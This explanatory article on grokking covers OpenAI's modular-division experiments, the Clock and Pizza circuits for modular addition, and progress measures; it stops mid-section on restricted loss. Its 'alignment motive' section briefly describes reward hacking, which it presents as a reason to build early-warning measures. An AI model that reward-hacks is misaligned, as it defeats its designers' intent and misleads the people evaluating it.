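# Grokking: from an accidental observation to progress measures and circuit efficiency

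## What grokking is and how it was found

Grokking is a delayed form of generalisation in neural networks. A network fits its training examples early, keeps failing on new examples for a long time afterwards, and then begins to answer those correctly too. Researchers at OpenAI discovered this by accident while training small networks on arithmetic, and described it in a January 2022 paper. Grokking is puzzling because, by the usual measures, the network has almost nothing left to gain from its training examples, yet further training on them takes it from failing on new examples to answering nearly all of them correctly. A theory of grokking has to explain why training moves a network away from a solution that already fits the data, and why this takes so long.

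### Training, loss and overfitting

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. To train one, researchers collect questions with their correct answers and split them into a training set and a test set. A program called the optimiser adjusts the weights to fit the training set. It does not use the test set, so accuracy on the test set shows whether the network has learned something that holds beyond its training examples. Many papers on grokking call the test set the "validation set".

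Where a question has a fixed list of possible answers, the network produces a raw score for each of them, the logit. A formula known as the softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities, and the loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that falls on the right answer $c$:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln p_c$$

With 97 possible answers and equal logits, every answer has probability 1/97 and the loss is about 4.6. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. The loss has no upper limit, and a network that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer has a far higher loss than one that gives every answer equal probability. Accuracy depends only on whether the right answer has the highest logit, so loss and accuracy can move separately, as they do in grokking. At each training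 step, the optimiser takes a batch of training examples, computes how the loss on them would change with each weight (the gradient), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The original grokking experiments used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the size of each weight's move using that weight's recent gradients.

A network overfits when it fits the training set in a way that does not carry over to new data. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) illustrates this with a wiggly line that passes through every dot on a chart but misses the next one. The usual sign is a test loss that starts to rise while the training loss is still falling. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* explains that researchers typically stop the run at that point. Grokking happens later in training, so they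 would not see it.

Nearly every explanation of grokking also uses the terms weight norm and weight decay. The weight norm is the overall size of the weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay is a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights towards zero, and several theories of grokking depend on this shrinking. At the settings OpenAI used most often (a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1), it removes a thousandth of every weight at each step, so a weight that no longer affected the loss would halve in about 700 steps.

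### Arithmetic without numbers

Each OpenAI experiment used examples from the table of a single operation, such as division modulo 97. The numbers run from 0 to 96 and wrap around like hours on a clock, and a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b. So 3/2 is 50, because 2 × 50 is 100, which is 3 more than 97. The full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, since division by 0 has no answer.

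Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, wrote each entry as an equation of five symbols, or tokens: a, the operation, b, the equals sign, and the answer. Every token is arbitrary, including those for the 97 numbers, so nothing in the input indicates that 50 comes after 49. Power and colleagues compare the task to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku.

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, first replaces each token in such an equation with an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the other weights. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier positions to later ones, and a small conventional network then updates the list at each position. By the last layer, the list at the equals sign can combine information from a, b and the operation, and a final step converts it into logits for the answer.

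Because the symbols are arbitrary, some operations that look different to a person are the same task for the network. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of one particular number, and multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the multiplication table for these numbers is the addition table modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. Division and subtraction are related in the same way, and Power and colleagues found that the network needed about the same share of the table for each. Researchers call a task in which every example follows one exact rule an algorithmic task.

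### What separates grokking from slow learning

A run groks when training accuracy becomes near-perfect early, while test accuracy stays poor for a long time before becoming near-perfect too. The definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, emphasises this delay, requiring that the network take much longer to generalise than to fit the training set.

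In a grokking run, the model fits the training examples early, and the late improvement appears only on the test set. When a task is simply hard to optimise, training accuracy itself climbs slowly or stays flat before it jumps, so further training is expected to help. Power and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Arvind Neelakantan and co-workers with a "grok-like" learning curve on an algorithmic task, but distinguish it from grokking because its training accuracy also improved late.

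Grokking's relation to double descent is less clear. In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model gets larger or as training goes on. The test loss in a grokking run also rises and then falls a second time. Power and colleagues nevertheless thought the two phenomena might be distinct, partly because the second fall came so late, after tens of thousands of passes through the training set in some runs, and partly because accuracy, unlike loss, never got worse on the way. The argument from accuracy is not very strong, because a test accuracy that starts at chance and stays there has no room to fall. Lauro Langosco of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues later argued, according to MIT Technology Review, that grokking and double descent are aspects of one phenomenon.

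### The forgotten run

The story that grokking was discovered by accident comes from a talk that Alethea Power, first author of the grokking paper, gave on 14 September 2022 at a networking dinner in OpenAI's San Francisco office. The transcript is in Girl Geek X's *OpenAI Lightning Talks (Video + Transcript)* (2022). The paper does not mention an accident. The team was teaching networks mathematics, and the networks kept getting perfect scores on the training equations and failing on all the others. Then, in Power's words, "we got lucky and by lucky I mean forgetful". A colleague went on holiday without stopping his run, and when he came back a week later, the network had learned the task. The team reproduced the effect many times, on a range of tasks and with two independent implementations, so a programming error is an unlikely cause.

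Quanta Magazine retells the story from this talk and adds that automatic testing alerted the rest of the team to the unexpected accuracy. MIT Technology Review doesn't mention a holiday. In its version, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, two of the paper's co-authors, wanted to know how many sums a language model must see before it can add any two numbers, and they left some experiments running for days instead of the hours they had intended. The accounts are broadly consistent, although Power mentioned only one colleague, whom he did not name, and MIT Technology Review names two people. Its date for the discovery, two years before March 2024, must be too late, because the finding was public by the spring of 2021, when Power, Burda and colleagues (2021) presented *Grokking* under the same title at a workshop on mathematical reasoning.

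The name comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where the Martian verb "grok" means to understand something so deeply as to merge with it.

### Division modulo 97

The network in the January 2022 paper was a transformer with two layers, a width of 128 (the length of the list of numbers at each position) and about 400,000 parameters, not counting the embeddings. Power and colleagues trained it on a random half of the division table, 4,656 equations, in their best-known run. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Test accuracy showed very little sign of generalisation until step 100,000 and took close to 1,000,000 steps to come near 100%. If the run used the paper's usual batch of 512 equations, the network needed at most about 110 passes through the training set to fit those equations and about 110,000 to generalise.

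The size of the delay depends on whether it is measured to the start or the end of the rise in test accuracy. Power and colleagues write that test accuracy began to rise only after 1,000 times as many steps as it took to fit the training data. But judging by the round numbers they give with their graph, the rise appears to have started after somewhat more than 100 times as many steps and ended after 1,000 times as many or more. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. Stopping at the first lasting rise in test loss would have ended this run within its first few hundred steps.

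Most experiments in the paper used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. According to the appendix, however, the headline run used plain Adam with no weight decay, which Power and colleagues chose to show how late generalisation can begin. Theories that attribute late generalisation to weight decay therefore need another explanation for this run, the most famous example of grokking.

The network generalised even though it was large enough to memorise its whole training set. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, estimate that small transformers of a similar kind can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Storing 4,656 arbitrary answers at 6.6 bits each takes about 31,000 bits, or roughly 39,000 parameters by their estimate, a tenth of what the OpenAI network had. Power and colleagues tested this directly by giving up to 3,000 training equations wrong answers. Every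 run still reached 100% training accuracy at about the same time as before, and up to 1,000 wrong answers did little harm to generalisation.

### Where the line falls

Researchers have drawn the line for what counts as a long delay in different places. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, count a run as grokking if training and test accuracy both pass 90% within 100,000 steps, at least 1,000 steps apart. If the gap is shorter, they call it comprehension; if only training accuracy passes 90%, memorisation; and if neither does, confusion. By these criteria, the division run described above counts as memorisation, because its test accuracy had barely moved by step 100,000.

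Song and Ye measure the delay from the first pass in which training accuracy reaches 99% to the first in which test accuracy reaches 98%, and they count any positive delay as grokking. They set the test threshold lower because in some runs test accuracy stayed above 98% for many passes before it caught up with training accuracy, and they did not want to call that grokking. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that changing the threshold from 95% to 99% can change the reported delay. Grokking times from different papers are therefore hard to compare, though no choice of threshold would remove a gap like the one in the division run.

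The learning curves also don't show what causes grokking. According to *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), fitting the data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are separate events, and the gaps between them can have different causes even when the curves look similar. Two networks may therefore both meet the definition of grokking through different mechanisms.

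### Less data, longer waits

Networks usually don't grok, even on algorithmic tasks. Power and colleagues saw grokking for every operation the network could learn, but mainly when the training set was close to the minimum size needed to generalise within the allotted steps. With more data, the training and test curves were closer together.

Power and colleagues measured the effect most carefully on the group S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements gives a third, so the table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. In most learning problems, a smaller training set leads to a lower final accuracy. Here the final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of training-set sizes, but networks trained on less data took longer to reach it. When the training set was around 25 to 30% of the table, each percentage point less raised the median number of steps to 99% test accuracy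 by 40 to 50%. These increases compound, so removing five percentage points of data, about 720 equations, multiplies the time by between 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4 and 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall slightly as the data shrank. Each median comes from seven runs with different random starting points. The steep rise was measured near the lower end of the workable range of training-set sizes, so the same rate may not apply to much larger ones. Power and colleagues saw a similar exponential pattern on all the algorithmic tasks their networks learned.

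The delay also depends on the size of the network. Song and Ye trained transformers of many sizes on half the table for division modulo various primes, with ten runs for each size. Networks below a certain size generalised with no delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise the training set. To find out why, they timed how long networks of each size took to fit an equally large set of random answers, which can only be memorised. Small networks learned the division rule faster than they memorised random answers. As the networks grew, memorisation sped up more steeply than rule-learning, and consistent delays began near the size at which the two took equally long.

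The match was not exact. The delays began at a size that differed systematically from the crossing, and the measured time to learn the rule may include some memorising. Still, the fitted curves implied that above a prime of about 168 no network size would grok in every run, and Song and Ye found none that did at 197 and 199. In this setting, then, a delay appears when memorising is the faster way to fit the training set, and it disappears when there is too much data.

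### What helped, and what the network never learned

Power and colleagues also compared training methods on S5, with a limit of 100,000 steps. All of them fitted the training set completely within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, so they differed only in how well they generalised. Weight decay helped by far the most, more than halving the data needed compared with most other interventions. Decay towards the network's starting weights also helped, but less than decay towards zero. The researchers concluded that a preference for small weights suits these tasks and explains part, but not all, of the benefit of weight decay. Random noise in the updates or the weights helped too. The network generalised only when the learning rate was within a range of about a factor of ten. Some generalisation occurred without weight decay or added noise, provided the training set covered a large part of the table.

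The amount of training data the network needed to generalise depended on the operation. Operations that give the same result when a and b are swapped, such as addition, tended to need less than similar operations that do not, such as subtraction. The network also learned a hybrid that divides when b is odd and subtracts when b is even. For some operations, it only memorised the training examples. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, for example, test accuracy did not rise within 100,000 steps even when the training set held 95% of the table. An exact rule behind the examples is evidently not enough for grokking within that limit.

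Power and colleagues guessed that grokking might occur because noise in training pushes the network towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and solutions in such regions generalise better. As a preliminary check, they trained a batch of networks on S5 until about half had generalised, and found a correlation of −0.80 between test accuracy and sharpness, the opposite of flatness. This association is strong, but it comes from one task and a single moment in training, and it cannot show whether the networks generalised because they had reached flat regions or reached them as they generalised.

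Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition as points in a plane. The numbers lay along a ring, and repeatedly adding 8 traced a path around it. The ring was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. The network's input did not identify the symbols as numbers or specify that they wrapped around. Power and colleagues did not work out how the network used the ring to add.

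## The modular-addition circuit

Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, worked out how a trained network can use a ring like the one in the OpenAI plot to add. He posted a first write-up in August 2022, and Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave the full account in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They studied the weights and internal values of a trained network until they could write its computation as a formula, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. Several theories of grokking compare a circuit that computes sums with one that stores them, so they depend on what the computing circuit is.

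The network was a one-layer transformer with a width of 128 and four attention heads, which run in parallel. The heads were followed by the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small conventional neural network with 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive or zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The network's input was a, b and an equals sign, and its task was to compute a + b modulo 113.

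Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. They used the whole training set at every step, with the learning rate and weight decay that OpenAI had used most often. The network fitted the training pairs quickly and learned to answer the others after around 10,000 steps. All five runs, each from different random starting weights, grokked.

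### Adding by rotation

Adding hours on a clock face means adding angles. The trained network does something similar at several frequencies at once. For frequency k, it represents the number a by the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Increasing a by 113 adds exactly k full turns, so the angle repeats every 113 numbers, just as the numbers do modulo 113. The ring in the OpenAI plot fits this picture. If each step of 8 moved one place around the ring, its frequency modulo 97 was 12 (or 85 in the other direction), because 12 × 8 is one less than 97.

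For a handful of frequencies, the embedding of $a$ contains $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle. In the sum 100 + 50, which is 37 modulo 113, the embedding at frequency 14 places 100 at 44/113 of a turn, because 14 × 100 = 1,400 leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by 113. It places 50 at 22/113 of a turn.

The attention and MLP layers then combine the two points using the identities for the cosine and sine of a sum. With $\theta_a = w_k a$ and $\theta_b = w_k b$ for the two angles, which add up to $w_k(a+b)$, these are:

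$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b + \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b$$

(The paper misprints the first product, with a where b should be.) In the example, the first line gives −0.262 − 0.602 = −0.864, the cosine of 66/113 of a turn. This is the angle for 37, since 14 × 37 = 518, which leaves a remainder of 66 when divided by 113.

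The output weights compare this point with every possible answer c by means of a third identity:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

This step is easy for a network because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants that the weights can store. The logit for c is a weighted sum of cosines over the frequencies, $\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. When c is the correct answer, every angle is a multiple of $2\pi$, so every cosine is 1.

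Combining a with b is harder because it requires multiplying the inputs, while a layer of neurons adds its inputs using fixed weights. Attention can multiply them because each head takes a weighted average of what it reads from a and from b, with weights that depend on both numbers. In the trained network, the weight on a was close to ½ + δ and the weight on b was close to ½ − δ, where δ was proportional to the difference between the values of a wave at a and at b. Multiplying δ by the embeddings produces terms such as $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$.

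Only two of the four heads multiplied in this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two had opposite patterns that cancelled, so together they only scaled up both embeddings and passed them on. On this account, the MLP layer must supply the products for the other frequencies.

### Why one frequency is not enough

The network in the main experiment used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency could in principle identify the right answer, because only the right answer gives a cosine of exactly 1, but some wrong answers give cosines very close to 1. The table shows the cosines for 100 + 50 and three candidate answers, with all frequencies weighted equally.

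| Frequency | Answer 37 (right) | Answer 38 | Answer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

At frequency 14, the answer 29 is almost indistinguishable from 37, because adding 8 moves a number nearly a full turn around that dial. Frequency 35 puts the two on opposite sides of its dial. Nanda and colleagues describe the sum as constructive interference, in which the waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. The right answer, 37, scores 5, while its neighbour 38 scores about −1.97 and the closest rivals, 21 and 53, score about 2.59.

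The correct answer's logit is 2.4 higher than those of the closest wrong answers, which is enough to pick it but not to give it a probability near 1. The softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities, so the network can lower its loss by making all the waves larger. If all the waves were equally large, each would need to be about seven times as large as in the table to match the trained network's test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Larger logits require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes.

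### The evidence for the formula

Nanda and colleagues found these waves with the Fourier transform, which splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies. A list of 113 values can contain 56 distinct frequencies. Only six had appreciable size in the embeddings, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of those, the key frequencies. The attention patterns, the neurons they plotted and the logits also varied periodically with a and b. Because the input symbols are arbitrary, this regularity is unlikely to have arisen by chance, but it does not by itself show how the network adds.

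The weights from neurons to logits gave more direct evidence. Ten directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each key frequency, accounted for nearly all of this matrix, leaving a remainder less than 0.55% of its size. Nanda and colleagues then measured the neurons' combined output along each direction, and the predicted $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ reproduced between 93% and 98% of its variance. The whole formula, with only five fitted coefficients, reproduced 95% of the variance in the 113 × 113 × 113 (about 1.4 million) logits.

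For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using waves of a single frequency and products of two such waves explained more than 85% of the variance. The network therefore mostly handles different frequencies in separate groups of neurons.

The remaining evidence came from ablation, which means removing or replacing a component to see what depends on it. Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with their formulas, or deleted what the formulas left out, and measured the test loss after each change.

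| Change to the trained network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything in the logits except the key frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the five-cosine formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

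Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Without the ten directions, the network did worse than one that gives all 113 answers equal probability, whose loss would be about 4.73. The small improvements in the middle of the table suggest that what the formula omits is mostly noise. They do not mean that more answers became correct, since accuracy was already close to 100%. These results are strong evidence that the output depends on the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$ at the key frequencies and on almost nothing else. The evidence about how the neurons produce those values is weaker, because fitting a neuron's output with a product of waves does not explain how the neuron multiplied.

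Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on other networks and concluded that every network that had trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the algorithm. The other four runs with the same design each used three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run. The formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits of a network trained on 70% of the pairs, but only 64% for one trained on 80%, which used just two frequencies. In two-layer networks, it explained between 84% and 92%.

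### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described a different way of adding on a circle. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with heads that gave every position the same weight. Attention with constant weights cannot multiply, but the networks that used it also learned the task. The paper calls Nanda's algorithm the Clock and the one found in the constant-attention network the Pizza.

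The Pizza algorithm begins with the same circles but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between a and b has the coordinates

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Its direction from the centre depends only on the sum a + b, so all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, inside the circle. Its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. The network then has to double the angle, and it can do this without multiplying. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The resulting logit is

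$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

which is the Clock logit times a factor that depends on the distance between a and b.

This factor is the algorithm's weak point. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. For example, at frequency 14 modulo 113, numbers that differ by 4 are almost exactly opposite, and the factor for 54 + 50 would be about 0.014. That frequency would contribute almost nothing, so the network would have to rely on others. Zhong and colleagues saw this dependence on several frequencies when they kept only some of the circles in the embeddings. The constant-attention network answered 33% of all pairs correctly with one circle and 91% with three. The network with ordinary attention answered every pair correctly with three.

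The two networks' outputs also differed. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from each circle, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the logits for the right answer varied for reasons other than the distance between a and b. Low values indicate Pizza and high values indicate Clock. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the other network scored 0.85.

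Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with settings between constant and ordinary attention. Networks close to constant attention learned Pizza, those close to ordinary attention learned Clock, and the transition was fairly sharp. In wider networks, the transition happened closer to ordinary attention, which they attribute to the MLP layer's greater capacity. Some networks near the transition may use Pizza for some frequencies and Clock for others.

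The distance factor also provides a check on Nanda's result. If a network ran Pizza at every frequency, a sum of plain cosines could explain at most 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance in its logits, because the sum doesn't vary with distance. Such a sum explained 95% in Nanda's main network, so that network was not running Pizza alone. In the network with two frequencies, it explained 64%, which is below the limit, so the fit is no reason to prefer Clock for that network.

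Many networks fitted neither description neatly. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement of numbers a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, citing Zhong and colleagues. But when Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to perfect test accuracy, only 34% had embeddings that passed their test for circles. Between 6% and 12% of deeper transformers passed. The rest showed lines, three-dimensional curves and other shapes that the researchers did not explain. Their test was strict, requiring each of the four main directions in the embeddings to follow an almost pure wave. A network with several circles of similar size might fail because those directions mixed two frequencies, so 34% may understate how many networks used circles.

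### Whether Clock and Pizza are really different

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute the division between Clock and Pizza. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both, along with the solutions found in simpler networks, are versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the original theorem, for example, a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 together determine its remainder after division by 91. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and only one candidate belongs to both sets.

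A prime modulus such as 113 has no exact sets of this kind because its only factors are 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues show that a neuron with a single frequency still responds to a group of numbers near one another on its dial. This group approximates the theorem's candidate set, and combining several frequencies leaves only one good answer.

This picture predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose the network chooses m frequencies at random and adds their cosines with equal weights, so that the right answer scores m. McCracken and colleagues prove that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its score if

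$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, an even chance of a lead of 10% requires m to be above 3.9, or four frequencies. Nanda's five runs used between three and five. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found such growth in networks trained on moduli across several orders of magnitude.

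McCracken and colleagues' proposal accounts well for the small number of frequencies, which neither the Clock nor the Pizza formula explains. It is less clear on whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. They compare their procedure to a general search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. Two networks can follow the same general procedure and still differ in which sums are hard for them, as Zhong's two networks did when restricted to some of their circles.

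Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock representation does not arise in practice. In their model, each neuron's total input before ReLU is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b at the same frequency, each shifted by some amount. If the two shifts are equal, the inputs to all neurons at that frequency form a disc, as the midpoints do in Pizza. If the shifts are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The Clock's circle cannot occur in either case.

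They tested this on hundreds of trained networks and on two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one Clock and one Pizza. In the published Clock network, the totals for the frequency they examined formed a disc, with two directions explaining more than 99% of the variance, just as in the Pizza network. In their own networks, the shifts were nearly equal with both constant and ordinary attention, and the two distributions were hard to tell apart.

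This is good evidence that networks with ordinary attention often feed their neurons the same kind of input as Pizza networks, but weaker evidence that the two kinds compute the answer identically. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the inputs to the neurons, whereas Zhong and colleagues reported differences in the logits, and networks can treat similar inputs differently. Moisescu-Pareja's networks also trained on 90% of all pairs with much weaker weight decay than Nanda's, and Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalises at once, without grokking. The result also does not explain away the two heads in Nanda's network that multiplied.

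McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in the first layer follow simple waves with no products, whereas Nanda and colleagues needed products to fit them. Part of the disagreement may come from where they measured. The simple-wave model describes a neuron's value before ReLU, while Nanda's fits describe its output afterwards. Applying ReLU to a sum of two waves creates products of waves, so both descriptions can hold for the same neuron.

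Zhong and colleagues had checked the MLP layer's output on every possible input and confirmed that the layer doubles the angle, but this did not explain how a whole layer of bent waves adds up to an accurate cosine. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), by Chun Hei Yip and colleagues, addresses that question by treating the layer as a numerical integration, in which many neurons with different shifts together approximate an integral.

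### Beyond addition

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, proposed extending the rotation strategy to other operations by replacing rotations with matrices. Each element of a group, such as one of the 120 rearrangements in S5, can be represented by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. Rotations are the special case for modular addition.

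The predicted formula fitted the logits much better for addition than for the other groups. In four networks trained on addition modulo 113, it explained 95% to 98% of the variance in the logits. It explained 46% to 68% in three networks trained on the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon, and 59% in one trained on S5. The matrices explained at least 90% of the variance in the embeddings of all these networks, so the networks appear to store the elements in the predicted form.

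According to McCracken and colleagues, Dashiell Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and concluded instead that the circuits were based on cosets. These are blocks of related elements, such as all the rearrangements that send the first object to the third place. A network that can tell which blocks the answer belongs to can find it by elimination, without multiplying matrices. McCracken and colleagues think this refutes the matrix account and supports their own, since their approximate sets for addition generalise exact cosets. In both accounts, networks use the structure of the group, but a close match between embeddings and matrices is evidently not enough to identify the algorithm.

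### What separately trained networks share

Networks that add by rotation do not all learn the same rotations. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53, each from a different random start. For each network, he looked for a small set of directions in the internal values that was enough to preserve accuracy and whose removal reduced accuracy to chance. He then fitted a linear map to the effect of adding 1 to the input.

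When each network grokked, this map became a set of pure rotations. Schiffman's method did not assume rotations in advance, so the result is a useful check on Nanda's analysis, which tested a formula the researchers had already proposed. The three networks performed the same kind of computation but, like Nanda's five runs, used different rotation speeds, so a description of one network's frequencies does not apply to another.

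Schiffman also found that the number of rotations depended on whether weight decay continued after grokking. When he kept training with weight decay, the set of directions grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the number of rotation speeds approached 26, the maximum for modulus 53. When he turned weight decay off, the networks kept only a few speeds.

His explanation is that weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, so one large wave incurs a larger penalty than several small ones. Four equally useful waves, each a quarter of the size, give the same lead for a quarter of the penalty, provided that they do not share weights. This does not easily explain why Nanda's networks had only three to five frequencies after 40,000 steps under weight decay. His networks and Nanda's differed in depth and modulus, either of which could affect how many frequencies survive.

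## Progress measures

Nanda and colleagues used a formula for the finished circuit to measure how much of it already existed in weights saved earlier in the same run. They found that the circuit had formed well before test accuracy jumped. They called the quantities they tracked "progress measures", a term from research on a different learning problem.

### Hidden progress on parities

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to solve sparse parities. The input is a string of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of k of them. The positions of these k bits are the same for every input, and the network has to find them from examples. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions.

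A learner that has two of the three positions in the set right but multiplies in a wrong third bit agrees with the correct answer exactly half the time, the same as guessing. The error rate therefore doesn't show whether the learner is getting closer. In most of the networks, the error rate stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly.

Barak and colleagues argue that training does not wander at random until it happens on the right set. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any later one, yet in a million trials no run succeeded near the start. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's starting weights and much less on which examples it then saw.

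Barak and colleagues explain that the gradient, averaged over all inputs, already favours the relevant bits at the start. Training gradually amplifies the corresponding weights without a visible change in the error rate. A hidden progress measure tracks this steady growth. For a simplified network, they proved that the error rate stays at or above 49% for almost all the time before success. In the main experiments, the network saw new examples at every step and had no fixed training set to memorise, so the delay was in learning the task at all. They saw grokking when they limited the number of examples.

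### Measures, correlates and forecasts

Nanda and colleagues define a hidden progress measure as a metric that precedes a sudden change, is causally linked to it and varies more smoothly. A quantity that merely changes when test accuracy does is a correlate, and it may be a consequence of the sudden change.

A forecast must meet a further standard because it states an outcome or a time before the event and can turn out wrong. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, argues that researchers should score early-warning signals by how early they give an alarm and how often they give one in runs where the change never comes. A quantity that rises smoothly before every jump can still fail this test if it also rises where no jump follows.

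*Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal definition in which a progress measure is any function of the network's parameters and the training step from which one can compute whether the phenomenon is occurring. This requirement is weaker because it has no condition on precedence or cause. For a fixed test set, test loss depends only on the parameters, so it would qualify as a progress measure for grokking, even though it is part of what the measure should explain.

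### The alignment motive

Nanda and colleagues wanted progress measures because of a concern in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Larger or longer-trained networks sometimes acquire new behaviour abruptly, and some of it is harmful. Nanda and colleagues give the example of reward hacking, in which a system obtains a high score in a way its designers did not want. They cite a 2022 finding by Alexander Pan and colleagues that enlarging a model by as little as 30% could cause it. Tests of behaviour would not detect the change until it happened, but a quantity inside the network that had been changing all along could give a warning.

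Jason Wei and colleagues had already shown that language models' loss falls smoothly with size while their scores on many benchmarks jump. But the loss does not explain why the jumps happen, and Nanda and colleagues hoped to learn this from circuits.

Two things weaken the analogy between grokking and these cases. Pan's reward hacking appeared in a comparison of models of different sizes, whereas grokking happens within a single training run, so a measure that works for one may not work for the other. Some reported jumps may also come from the scoring, because an all-or-nothing score can leap while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the mechanisms inside networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that this explains some cases but not all. Scoring does not account for grokking, because test loss, which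 is continuous, also fell suddenly in Nanda's run.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Both of Nanda's main measures are losses of an altered network. For each candidate answer c, the logits for all pairs (a, b) form a 113 × 113 table. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites the table as a sum of 12,769 terms, nearly all of them a wave in a multiplied by a wave in b. Each key frequency has four such products, because each wave can be a cosine or a sine, so the five key frequencies account for 20 terms.

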